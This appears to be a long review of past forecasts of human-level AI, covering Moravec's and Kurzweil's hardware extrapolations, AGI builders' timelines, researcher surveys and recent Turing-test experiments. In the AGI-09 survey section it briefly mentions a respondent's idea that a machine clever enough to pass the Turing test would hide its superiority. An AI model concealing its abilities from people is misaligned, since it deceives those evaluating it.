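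Chip engineers also had reasons to expect a slowdown. For decades, smaller transistors had used less power, so designers could run each generation of chips faster without overheating. That trend was ending when Kurzweil's book came out, and university courses already covered the problem. Some of the fast progress around 2000 was probably temporary, because manufacturers were racing to beat the industry's published schedule. Kurzweil extended the curve without asking whether its causes would last.

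*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* also objects that Kurzweil filled a chapter with technologies that had improved exponentially, such as memory chips and disk drives, but left out the many that had not.

Kurzweil replied that exponential growth does not depend on any one technology. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the industry moved to transistors, and he expected another technology to take over when silicon chips reached their limits around 2019. He suggested three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes and computing with molecules. None of these had replaced the ordinary silicon chip by 2026, although manufacturers were stacking memory chips. Most of the gains came from graphics processors, which are silicon chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Kurzweil was right that a change of design would keep the trend going, but the change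 did not bring the acceleration his forecasts depended on.

### How fast computing became cheaper

Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* mentions a $1,600 Apple laptop with just over 500 MIPS in its 1999 version and a $1,099 one with about 10,000 MIPS in its 2008 version. Speed per dollar had risen about 29 times in eight or nine years, doubling every 1.7 to 1.9 years. The yearly doubling he reported in 1998 had already ended, at least for Apple laptops.

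Later figures are similar. Honigmann reports that a dollar bought about 48 billion computations per second by the time of Kurzweil's 2024 book, 4,000 times as many as in 2005. That implies a doubling time of about 1.6 years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimated doubling time of about two years for the graphics processors used in machine learning. It adds that chips gained up to another factor of ten by using less precise numbers, which AI programs can often tolerate.

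The launch price of Nvidia's fastest data-centre processors rose by 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, or about 40 times, rather than staying near $1,000, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Anyone who plotted the speed of the best chip each year and ignored its price would therefore have overestimated how fast computing was becoming cheaper.

In about 2024, $1,000 bought 48 trillion computations per second, at 48 billion per dollar. In an interview about the same book, Kurzweil gave the radio programme Science Friday a higher figure of 135 billion per dollar, or 135 trillion for $1,000. Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, falls between the two. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, has a similar theoretical speed of about 83 trillion calculations per second.

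Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore good, though probably a few years too late. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10 quadrillion calculations per second by 2020, which was too early. In about 2024, it still bought 70 to 210 times less than that. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.5 to two years, the gap would close between 2033 and 2040.

These comparisons are rough. A graphics card rarely reaches its theoretical speed, and multiplying two low-precision numbers is not the same as executing one of Moravec's instructions. If the figures are wrong by a factor of ten, the dates move by five to seven years, which could make Moravec's forecast slightly early but would not make Kurzweil's forecast of 2020 correct.

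Moravec's forecast for memory was less accurate. He estimated that the brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and he expected computers to keep having about one megabyte for each MIPS, as they had throughout their history. The RTX 4090 is close to his target for speed, but its 24,000 megabytes of memory are about 1/4,000 of what he thought a brain needs. In practice, memory limits what people can run on a cheap machine more than speed does.

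### Training runs and $1,000 machines

Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures for the brain are speeds, measured in calculations per second. Researchers usually compare AI systems by the total number of calculations used in training, which may take months on thousands of chips. That total can't be compared directly with a speed.

OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, and around 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest known training runs of 2025. A machine running at Moravec's 100 trillion instructions per second does about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so it would need more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4 and about 160,000 years to train one of the largest 2025 models.

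A person's brain also learns over many years, so its total calculations over those years make a fairer comparison with training a model. At Moravec's rate, a brain does about 6 × 10²² calculations in its first 20 years, and developers used about 300 times as many to train GPT-4. At Kurzweil's higher rate, they used only about three times as many. The choice of rate, *B*, makes little difference to the hardware date, but it affects whether modern training seems to use far more computation than a brain does in 20 years or a roughly comparable amount.

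Using a trained model takes far less computing than training it. A language model does roughly two calculations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for each word or part of a word it produces. A machine with Moravec's brain-equivalent speed could in theory run a 100-billion-parameter model at 500 words or parts of words a second, but the parameters would not fit in an RTX 4090's memory.

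Moravec had foreseen this division of labour. In 1998 he suggested that large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would learn from huge sets of examples, and that the manufacturer would then copy the results into every robot. He was right about the arrangement but greatly underestimated the scale. If GPT-4's training took three months, its computers did about 25,000 times as many calculations per second as he estimated for a brain.

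Moravec also misjudged what people would pay. The supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to exceed that estimate within a decade, and IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 100 trillion calculations per second in 2005. But he asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to create one artificial human when there were millions of real ones, and concluded that human-like machines would make economic sense only once their computers cost about $1,000.

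Forecasts based on the power of a $1,000 computer overlooked that one machine can serve millions of customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. A company can recover that cost because it trains the model once and then sells access to it many times. The computing power that $1,000 buys was therefore of little use for predicting when capable AI would appear, although it still matters for a robot that has to carry its own computer.

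### Hardware or ideas

John McCarthy, Moravec's supervisor at Stanford, took the opposite view of what AI was missing. Moravec recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI, and joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" to supply the theory. If McCarthy was right, hardware trends cannot be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because the missing part is theory. Armstrong and Sotala made the same objection decades later.

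*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives Moravec's position that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". His main evidence was that AI researchers had used computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became vastly more powerful in that time, but AI funding got tighter and more groups shared it, so each group bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Critics pointed to 30 years of slow progress, but in his view researchers had spent those years working with the computing power of an insect.

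Moravec also argued that better methods appeared once computers were fast enough to run them. When common computers reached about 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programs that read printed text used rules that programmers had written for recognising parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. A 1992 Carnegie Mellon program learned to recognise spoken words from hundreds of hours of recordings, using a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of specialised circuits. He expected learning of all kinds to become more important as computers got faster.

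The next 25 years mostly supported this. Researchers had known how to train neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, since the 1980s. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained one for less than a week on two gaming graphics cards, which cost about $500 each, and beat every rival by a wide margin in a major image-recognition contest. The main changes since the 1980s were greater computing power and a larger supply of labelled photographs.

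Even if someone in 2005 had known exactly how to build GPT-3 and had collected all its training text, training it on Blue Gene/L, which ran at 100 trillion calculations per second, would have taken about 100 years. McCarthy's Einsteins might have found a more efficient method, but nobody could have used GPT-3's at the time.

Progress also depended on new ideas. Even with a faster computer, Project Halo's experts would have had to enter chemistry by hand. Language models needed a different method and a new design, the transformer, published in 2017. The transformer lets a computer process all the words of a training passage at once, so it used graphics processors much better than earlier designs. Researchers probably looked for such a design because they already had the processors, so it's hard to divide the credit between the design and the hardware.

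The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, asked on one page whether researchers might discover the "secret sauce" of AI only when the computing power to run it was already cheap and plentiful. Progress would then come in a jump. Language models did improve quickly, but their developers had to spend far more on each new generation, so there was no large stock of idle computing power for one discovery to put to use.

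Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". In an interview for Edge's *The Singularity*, he called the software the more controversial part of his forecast. He argued that researchers would copy it from the brain, since scanners were getting sharper every year, databases of scans were doubling in size, and scientists had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this progress into years of software development, so he had no good reason to expect the software at about the same time as the hardware.

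Kurzweil was roughly right about when software would make a big advance, but mostly for the wrong reason. He had mentioned learning networks as one possible approach, but he expected engineers to succeed in the end by reverse-engineering the brain. By the mid-2020s, software could write essays, pass university exams and hold a conversation, although researchers had not copied the brain. In 2024 they published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a person's.

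The table measures Moravec's forecast for home computers from 2030 and uses theoretical speeds for all the hardware.

| Forecast | Date named | Outcome | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: supercomputers match the brain | by about 2008 | 2005 | −3 |
| Moravec: $1,000 computers match the brain | before 2030 | about 2024 | about −6 |
| Moravec: lizard-like robots do simple chores | 2010 | not reached | at least +16 |
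| Moravec: robots with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | – | still open |
| Kurzweil: supercomputers match the brain | about 2010 | 2011 | +1 |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 computers match the brain | about 2020 | not reached | at least +6 |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | – | depends on the rules |

The 2011 entry refers to Japan's K computer, which reached 10 quadrillion calculations per second that November. Extrapolation worked well for supercomputers and reasonably well for cheap computers, as long as forecasters did not assume that progress would speed up. It was much worse at predicting what the machines would be able to do. By Moravec's measure, Blue Gene/L had the power of a human brain in 2005, but nobody had a program that could make it behave like a lizard.

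Moravec wrote in 2008 that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skills after their computers matched the whole brain, because brains would then have to have some ability that computers lacked. By 2026 computers had passed his threshold, and robots still could not match a child at handling unfamiliar objects. He could reply that few robots carry that much computing power, and that they also lack sensitive skin and years of practice. Missing data and poor hands are ordinary engineering problems, so the robots' failure doesn't show that brains have a special ability. But forecasting when the robot Moravec predicted for 2040 will arrive also requires forecasting progress on data and hands, which his chart of MIPS per $1,000 doesn't measure.

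## Forecasts by people building general AI

While Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated hardware trends, a few of their contemporaries were trying to write the software, and they based their dates on their own plans. Such a builder starts with a design he believes is nearly right, lists the parts he still has to write, estimates how long each will take with the staff he hopes to hire, and adds up the years. He knows the project better than anyone, so outsiders find his estimate hard to check. But if the design is wrong, both the list and the date are useless. Most of these builders called their goal *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly the same as human-level AI.

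### The Singularity Institute's best guess

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that a "seed AI" would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, according to the entry on him in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI forecasts. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, getting better at it each time.

The original forecast is slightly older and more cautious. Yudkowsky, then about 20, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build such a program. On a page of its website archived on 17 October 2000, the institute gave the same years as its "best guess" for when its own AI would surpass people. In the next sentence, which is missing from the archive's version, the institute described this as only a guess, "heavily contingent on funding levels". *Is rushing friendly AI our best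 hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the full passage.

Yudkowsky's dates had changed a lot in the previous two years. In a March 1999 message that den Otter (1999) quoted on a futurist mailing list, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI and 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own design. That September, in *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things". He wanted to finish by 2005.

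Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky (1999) published *The Plan to Singularity*, which set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and warned that this was "not the most likely date". He chose it because he feared that somebody would use nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to destroy humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first. The date was a deadline based on need, like Warner's target for driverless combat vehicles. Yet by October 2000 the institute was giving 2010 as a likely date. Yudkowsky had some reason for the change, since he now thought a small private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources, but he may also have aimed at 2010 for so long that it had come to seem probable.

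He had planned the steps by working backwards from the finished AI through 14 stages to a new programming language, Flare. But he admitted he had no finished design for Flare. His first AI system was also just an idea, and he thought turning it into a design would take at least a month.

The institute launched Flare as an open-source project in July 2001 and later dropped it to concentrate on making AI safe, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of a Wikipedia article. Its other main product was theory, including *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which divided the mind into five levels, from code up to deliberation. The institute had built no seed AI by 2010, and nobody had built an AI that surpassed people in general ability by late 2026. The forecast was therefore at least 16 years too early measured from 2010, and at least 6 years too early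 measured from the end of its range.

Yudkowsky had been very confident in that range. In October 2001, he wrote in *Re: Posthuman Politics* that 2005–2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum", or 2005–2025 if nobody made an organised effort. He called a date of 2050 absurd, but added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." Others on the mailing list had warned him. One member had pointed out that AI researchers kept embarrassing themselves with overconfident dates, and Leitl (2000), replying in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, expected the probability to peak slightly after 2020.

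People disagree about whether Yudkowsky has retracted the forecast. Garfinkel (2022) wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work mainly because it neglected the dangers of AI, and had never publicly taken his missed dates into account. Defenders pointed to his website, where he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. In a later essay, he also quoted his 1999 estimate and described his younger self as "plainly and simply wrong". This is a general retraction, and it doesn't show how much he changed the way he forecasts.

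### Goertzel and Voss

Ben Goertzel, who later co-wrote a survey of AI researchers' timeline forecasts, made his best-known forecast after an earlier project had failed. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) reported that his company had spent 1997 to 2000 turning an incomplete design for a "real AI" into a detailed one, and had written much of the code. The company closed in 2001, and he started a new one, Novamente.

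In 2006 Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", which implies 2016. In April 2007, Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* reported his claim that a Manhattan Project-scale effort could produce general AI in under a decade, and remarked that he probably had a vested interest. In another talk from these years he suggested 2020 for the field as a whole, and said Novamente could build general AI in five years with enough money.

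Goertzel meant the ten years as more than a prediction. In an essay on the same theme, which the blog post *It's coming, folks. Make sure you know WHAT it is!* (2014) copied, he proposed thinking about the date as an athlete thinks about an upcoming game. That attitude may help someone working toward a goal, but it is a poor basis for estimating their chance of success.

By 2016 Novamente had used its software to control virtual pets, and Goertzel had released part of it as OpenCog, a free toolkit for AI researchers. Neither was close to human-level AI, so the date error is at least +10 years if the condition about effort is ignored. In early 2024 Goertzel thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years.

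Peter Voss is harder to score because his reputation for optimism isn't a forecast of a specific year. He had sold a software company in South Africa and spent ten years studying intelligence before he founded Adaptive AI in 2001. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described a prototype that would learn new subjects on its own. Contemporaries grouped him with Goertzel as someone who expected general AI very soon. Danaylov (2014), who interviewed him in *Peter Voss*, described his optimism as "revised".

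Voss did build something that customers would pay for. According to *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, the page for a later interview, he founded Smart Action in 2008, and the company used his AI engine to automate phone calls. But answering calls is a specific task, and the engine did not become a general intelligence.

### Steps that are not on the list

The planning fallacy affects even people who have done similar work before. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took more than 55.

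Those students at least knew what a finished thesis looks like. Nobody had ever built a general AI, so a builder could list only the problems he had already noticed. Suppose he lists ten steps, each a year's work, and each step he finishes reveals on average *r* new steps of the same size. The project will then take:

total years = 10 / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0, he finishes in ten years, as planned. If *r* is 0.5, he needs 20 years, and if it is 0.8, he needs 50. If *r* is 1 or more, new problems appear at least as fast as he solves the old ones, and he should not expect to finish. Adding up the steps on the list means assuming that *r* is 0. Yudkowsky knew this was unrealistic, and warned in his plan that the first AI system would very likely need further research insights and redesigns. But a warning like this is hard to convert into years, because the list contains no information about *r*.

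Yudkowsky later said he had arrived at 2005–2020 by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. The students' worst-case estimates suggest that the problem with this method is that people who start from a plan allow for some trouble, but usually not enough.

The usual remedy is to ignore the details of the plan and ask how long similar projects took, which psychologists call the *outside view*. In a 2008 debate, later collected as a book, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how well this works for AI. Hanson preferred comparisons with past changes in the economy. Yudkowsky replied that such comparisons work for ordinary tasks but not for something as new as a self-improving machine. He argued that people have to reason from causes in that case and accept loose, qualitative conclusions.

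His objection has some force on the question of what a superhuman AI would do to the economy. It is a much weaker defence of dates like 2010, since loose, qualitative conclusions don't provide a year either. The dates that earlier AI researchers had given for their own work were also an obvious set of comparable cases.

### The money that never came

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both made their forecast dates conditional on funding, and neither got as much as he wanted. A defender can therefore argue that their forecasts were never tested.

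Yudkowsky wrote in a 2001 essay that he thought he would have a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005 if somebody gave him $100 million a year. Goertzel's condition was vaguer. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a conference that year, noted that he now said he had seven years left, and that his original forecast of ten years had assumed "we really tried". But if the ten years begin only when the serious effort does, he should still have had ten left.

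If a design is nearly right, a modest budget should be enough to complete the early steps roughly on schedule, so even projects with little money provide some evidence about their designs. Yudkowsky considered the first version of Flare the easiest and most conventional project in his plan, but the institute abandoned the language. This is weak evidence, because the institute had also changed its priorities. Webmind is a better test, since a paid team worked for about three years on a design that Goertzel believed in. Project Halo and Todai Robot had years of funding for the narrower goal of answering exam questions, and they missed their aims too.

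Voss paid for some of his research by selling a product, which causes a different problem. The title of Emerj's interview with him, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, describes the position of any such company fairly well. The company needs customers to pay for the research, but customers want a machine that does one job reliably, so the engineers spend their time on that. Lack of money can therefore hold back research even at a company with income.

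Some of the money arrived later. In December 2017 SingularityNET, a project led by Goertzel, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens. Nearly nine years later, it had not produced human-level AI. Much larger sums went to companies with other designs. OpenAI spent more on training GPT-4 than Yudkowsky had wanted for a year, and GPT-4 was far more capable than anything the earlier builders had made.

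The defenders are right that money mattered. But language models needed enormous amounts of text and computation, and the Singularity Institute had written in 2000 that it did not expect general intelligence to appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". There is little reason to think $100 million a year would have made its design work. Nobody can prove that Yudkowsky would not have found a better design with enough money, but blaming every failure on too little funding makes the forecast impossible to disprove.

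A builder can let readers check his forecast early by naming the funding he needs and a near-term milestone. For example, he might say that with $5 million he will have a program by 2008 that can learn any new board game from its printed rules. If he gets the money but misses the milestone, readers will know in 2008 that his later dates are probably wrong too.

### Legg's distribution

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, forecast when the field as a whole would reach human-level AI, without making his dates conditional on funding. He published them on his blog, usually at the end of the year. In 2009 he wrote that human-level AI was most likely to arrive around 2025, with an average date of 2028 and a 90% chance between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe.

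On 31 December 2011 he said that his prediction was unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, which make the mean later than the peak. Counting from 2011, the mean is 17 years away and the peak 14, and these two numbers determine the whole distribution. The mean divided by the peak equals *e* to the power of 1.5σ², where σ is the width of the curve on a logarithmic scale, so σ is about 0.36.

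| Version | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong interview, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Calculated from the blog post of December 2011 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

The middle dates are nearly the same, but the late ones differ by 14 years. Legg probably had a firm view about the 2020s and a much vaguer one about how long AI might take if it didn't arrive in that decade.

His reasoning was closer to Moravec's than to Yudkowsky's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially for decades, which would increase the value of learning programs that could use them. This turned out to be a good description of how language models developed. His forecast didn't depend on finishing a list of components, so it was less exposed to the planning fallacy, but he still had to guess how much computing power and data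 would be enough.

In the same interview, Legg kept his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028, as Lifeboat Foundation reported. In a later interview, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he applied the 50% to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that, or in 2031–2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Grading the 2011 forecast will require deciding which of the two he meant by "human-level".

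Legg also predicted in December 2011 that an "impressive proto-AGI" would exist within eight years, by the end of 2019. He meant a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, used one network to play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. The date error is +3 years if Gato counts, and larger if hearing is essential.

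Legg's main forecast can't be graded simply as right or wrong, because he gave probabilities. The Boys Who Cried AI entry *Shane Legg* lists it as incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI, but Legg had given that outcome a 90% chance. A forecaster who had put the chance of human-level AI by 2018 at 60% would have given the actual outcome only 40%. The outcome favours Legg's forecast over that one by 90 to 40, or a little more than two to one.

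Later outcomes won't show whether he was well calibrated either. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, it will fall between his 50% and 90% dates, a range to which he gave 40% probability. If it arrives after 2050, he could still have been well calibrated, because he gave that a 10% chance. If he had made 50 separate forecasts with the same percentiles, about five of the events should arrive after the 90% date. If 20 did, his distributions would clearly be too narrow.

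A single event is more informative about a narrow forecast than a wide one. Yudkowsky put 90% of the probability on 2005–2020, so he gave at most a 10% chance to what happened. Leitl, who expected the peak slightly after 2020, must have given it a much higher chance. If he gave it 50%, the outcome favours his forecast over Yudkowsky's by at least five to one.

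## Surveys of researchers, 2005 to 2012

Legg gave only his own probabilities, but from 2005 several people put similar questions to groups of researchers. Their surveys are the best evidence of what was expected by people in or near the field who did not publish a date themselves.

### How a survey produces a date

Suppose a survey asks five researchers by what year they think there is a 50% chance of human-level AI, and they answer 2020, 2030, 2040, 2080 and "never". The median is the middle answer, 2040. An average can't be calculated because "never" is not a number. The median also doesn't depend on how late the later answers are, so it would still be 2040 if the fourth researcher had answered 2800.

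But the median depends heavily on who answers. If the organisers also invite two enthusiasts, who write 2022 and 2025, the median of the seven answers moves ten years earlier, to 2030, although nobody has changed their forecast.

Many surveys ask for the years by which human-level AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and take a separate median for each. The three published dates may come from three different people, so they don't show whether most respondents were unsure or whether each was confident about a different decade.

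### The AGI-09 survey

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers interested in building general AI. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others worked at companies or independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey about four AI milestones: passing the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality scientific work, and surpassing human intelligence.

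AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives 2020 as the median date for a 10% chance of AI passing the Turing test, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who later ran their own surveys, put the median dates for a 50% chance at 2030 for third-grade work and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

The 50% dates are slightly uncertain because the form asked for a "best estimate". Most people seem to have read this as the year with a 50% chance, but AI Impacts noticed that one respondent apparently meant something else. Other readings can give different dates. For example, Legg's most likely year was earlier than his 50% year.

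The individual answers varied widely. A 2010 blog post about the results, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, reports that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, and that a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman AI. Destinyland's post on the technology site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, reports that seven people expected Nobel-level AI within 20 years, and that five of them expected superhuman intelligence along with it.

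With only 21 answers, the survey's median would be imprecise even if the respondents were a random sample of a larger group. That group's median would then lie between the sixth and sixteenth earliest answers with about 97% confidence. The sixteenth answer for the Turing test was later than the 2040s, so the group's median could have been 2050.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, stress that their experts disagreed strongly about the order of the milestones as well as the timing. Almost everyone put superhuman AI last or level with another milestone, but they did not agree on the order of the other three. One respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass the test would have to hide its superiority. Another suggested that passing third grade might come first, because advances in language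 processing could produce a program that passed the exam without being as intelligent as a child. This is close to what happened, since language models were passing much harder exams by 2023.

The survey also asked what dates respondents would give if general AI research received $100 billion a year, though a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms. Their dates changed by only a few years. Ben Goertzel had made his own forecast depend on funding, but most of his respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some expected huge budgets to slow the work by turning scholars into administrators or making it harder to dissent from the favoured approach. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere because the people expressing them would have gained the most from extra funding.

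The respondents probably underestimated how much funding would matter, given what developers later spent on language models. But a crash programme in 2009 might have failed, because researchers would have had to choose a method before anyone knew which would benefit most from the spending.

### Other surveys of the period

Most figures in the table come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The middle date column gives the median 50% date where the survey asked for probabilities, and the median prediction where it did not.

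| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | 10% | 50% or prediction | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies | the power and knowledge to build machines equivalent to the human brain | – | 2085 | – |
| AI@50, 2006 | academics and students at a conference for the field's 50th anniversary | computers simulating every aspect of human intelligence | – | after 2056 | – |
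| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | – | 2030–2050 | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference attendees | passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 conference attendees | human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe intervenes | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 37 people interviewed | AI about as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
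| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

At AI@50, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". At most 18% expected success within 50 years, so the median answer was "more than 50 years", which doesn't give an exact year. The question was also the most demanding in the table because it asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence. A machine could do most jobs without simulating some of those aspects, such as grief or a sense of smell.

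Alexander Kruel, a blogger, set an easier target by leaving out any skill that needs hands or social judgement. This may help to explain why his survey's median is the earliest. The answers he collected include the forecast Legg gave in his 2011 LessWrong interview.

The surveys from 2009 onwards all have 50% dates between 2035 and 2050, but they are not fully independent, because their samples came partly from the same small community. Respondents in the AGI-09 survey, the Oxford survey and one of Müller and Bostrom's four groups came from conferences connected with general AI, and about half of Kruel's respondents worked on general AI.

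### Who goes to a conference on general AI

Researchers who attend conferences on building general AI are likely to expect it sooner than their colleagues, because those who think it is a century away have little reason to go. Those working on it may also underestimate how long it will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. AI Impacts gives both reasons for expecting a bias towards early dates, but adds that these researchers also have the most relevant expertise. A survey of only people with no interest in general AI would lose that expertise.

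The 2006 and 2007 polls have a different weakness. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes for an online reading group, warns that several of the surveys were informal and that many respondents were probably not AI experts, particularly in the Bainbridge, AI@50 and Klein polls. Klein was an enthusiast for general AI, and most of his 888 respondents knew him or his work. The large sample makes the median more stable but doesn't remove this kind of bias.

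AI@50 and AGI-09 asked about different things, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure the bias. At AI@50, 82% answered "more than 50 years" or "never", while the median at AGI-09 was 31 years. Müller and Bostrom's results are more useful here because they put the same question to all four of their groups. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives median 50% dates of 2040 for people at conferences on general AI, 2048 for people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek AI association. These differences are in the expected direction, but the fourth group, drawn from the 100 most-cited AI researchers, also gave a median of 2040.

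This suggests that the bias was small, or that a similar bias affected who replied. Only 29 of the top 100 answered. If their median was 2040, about 15 of them expected human-level AI by then, and the survey contains no information about the other 71. Researchers with no interest in the question were probably the least likely to reply. The Greek survey had a response rate of 10%. From 2016, organisers tried to reduce this bias by inviting everyone who had published at certain large machine-learning conferences, though most of them still didn't reply.

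From about 2012, Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability over the previous 20 years. He asked about past progress to try to avoid the optimism in predictions about the future. About half the answers were between 5% and 10% of the way. At that rate, a subfield starting from nothing would need 200 to 400 years to reach human level.

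Hanson's method has the advantage that researchers know more about their past work than about the future. But his estimate of 200 years assumes that progress continues at the same speed. Only one of the six people he asked about acceleration had seen any, but image recognition and language processing both improved much faster over the next decade than in the previous two decades. Extrapolating from 2012 at a constant rate was therefore a poor way to forecast progress in at least those subfields.

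### Turing tests since 2024

The Turing test is the only AGI-09 milestone that researchers have since tested directly in controlled experiments. In the simpler, two-party version, a judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is human. When researchers told the models to adopt a particular character, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time. But judges can also do badly in this version by assuming that every partner is human.

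In Turing's original three-party game, a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person, so a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. Jones and Bergen reported the first large success in this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and published a fuller account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

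They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged messages with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose one as the human. The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. The table shows how often judges chose the machine.

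| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

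Five minutes is short, and the typical game had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which also reached at least 50%.

In May 2026 a Finnish team removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. They also asked the model to write its own role instructions, which reduced their influence on the result. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

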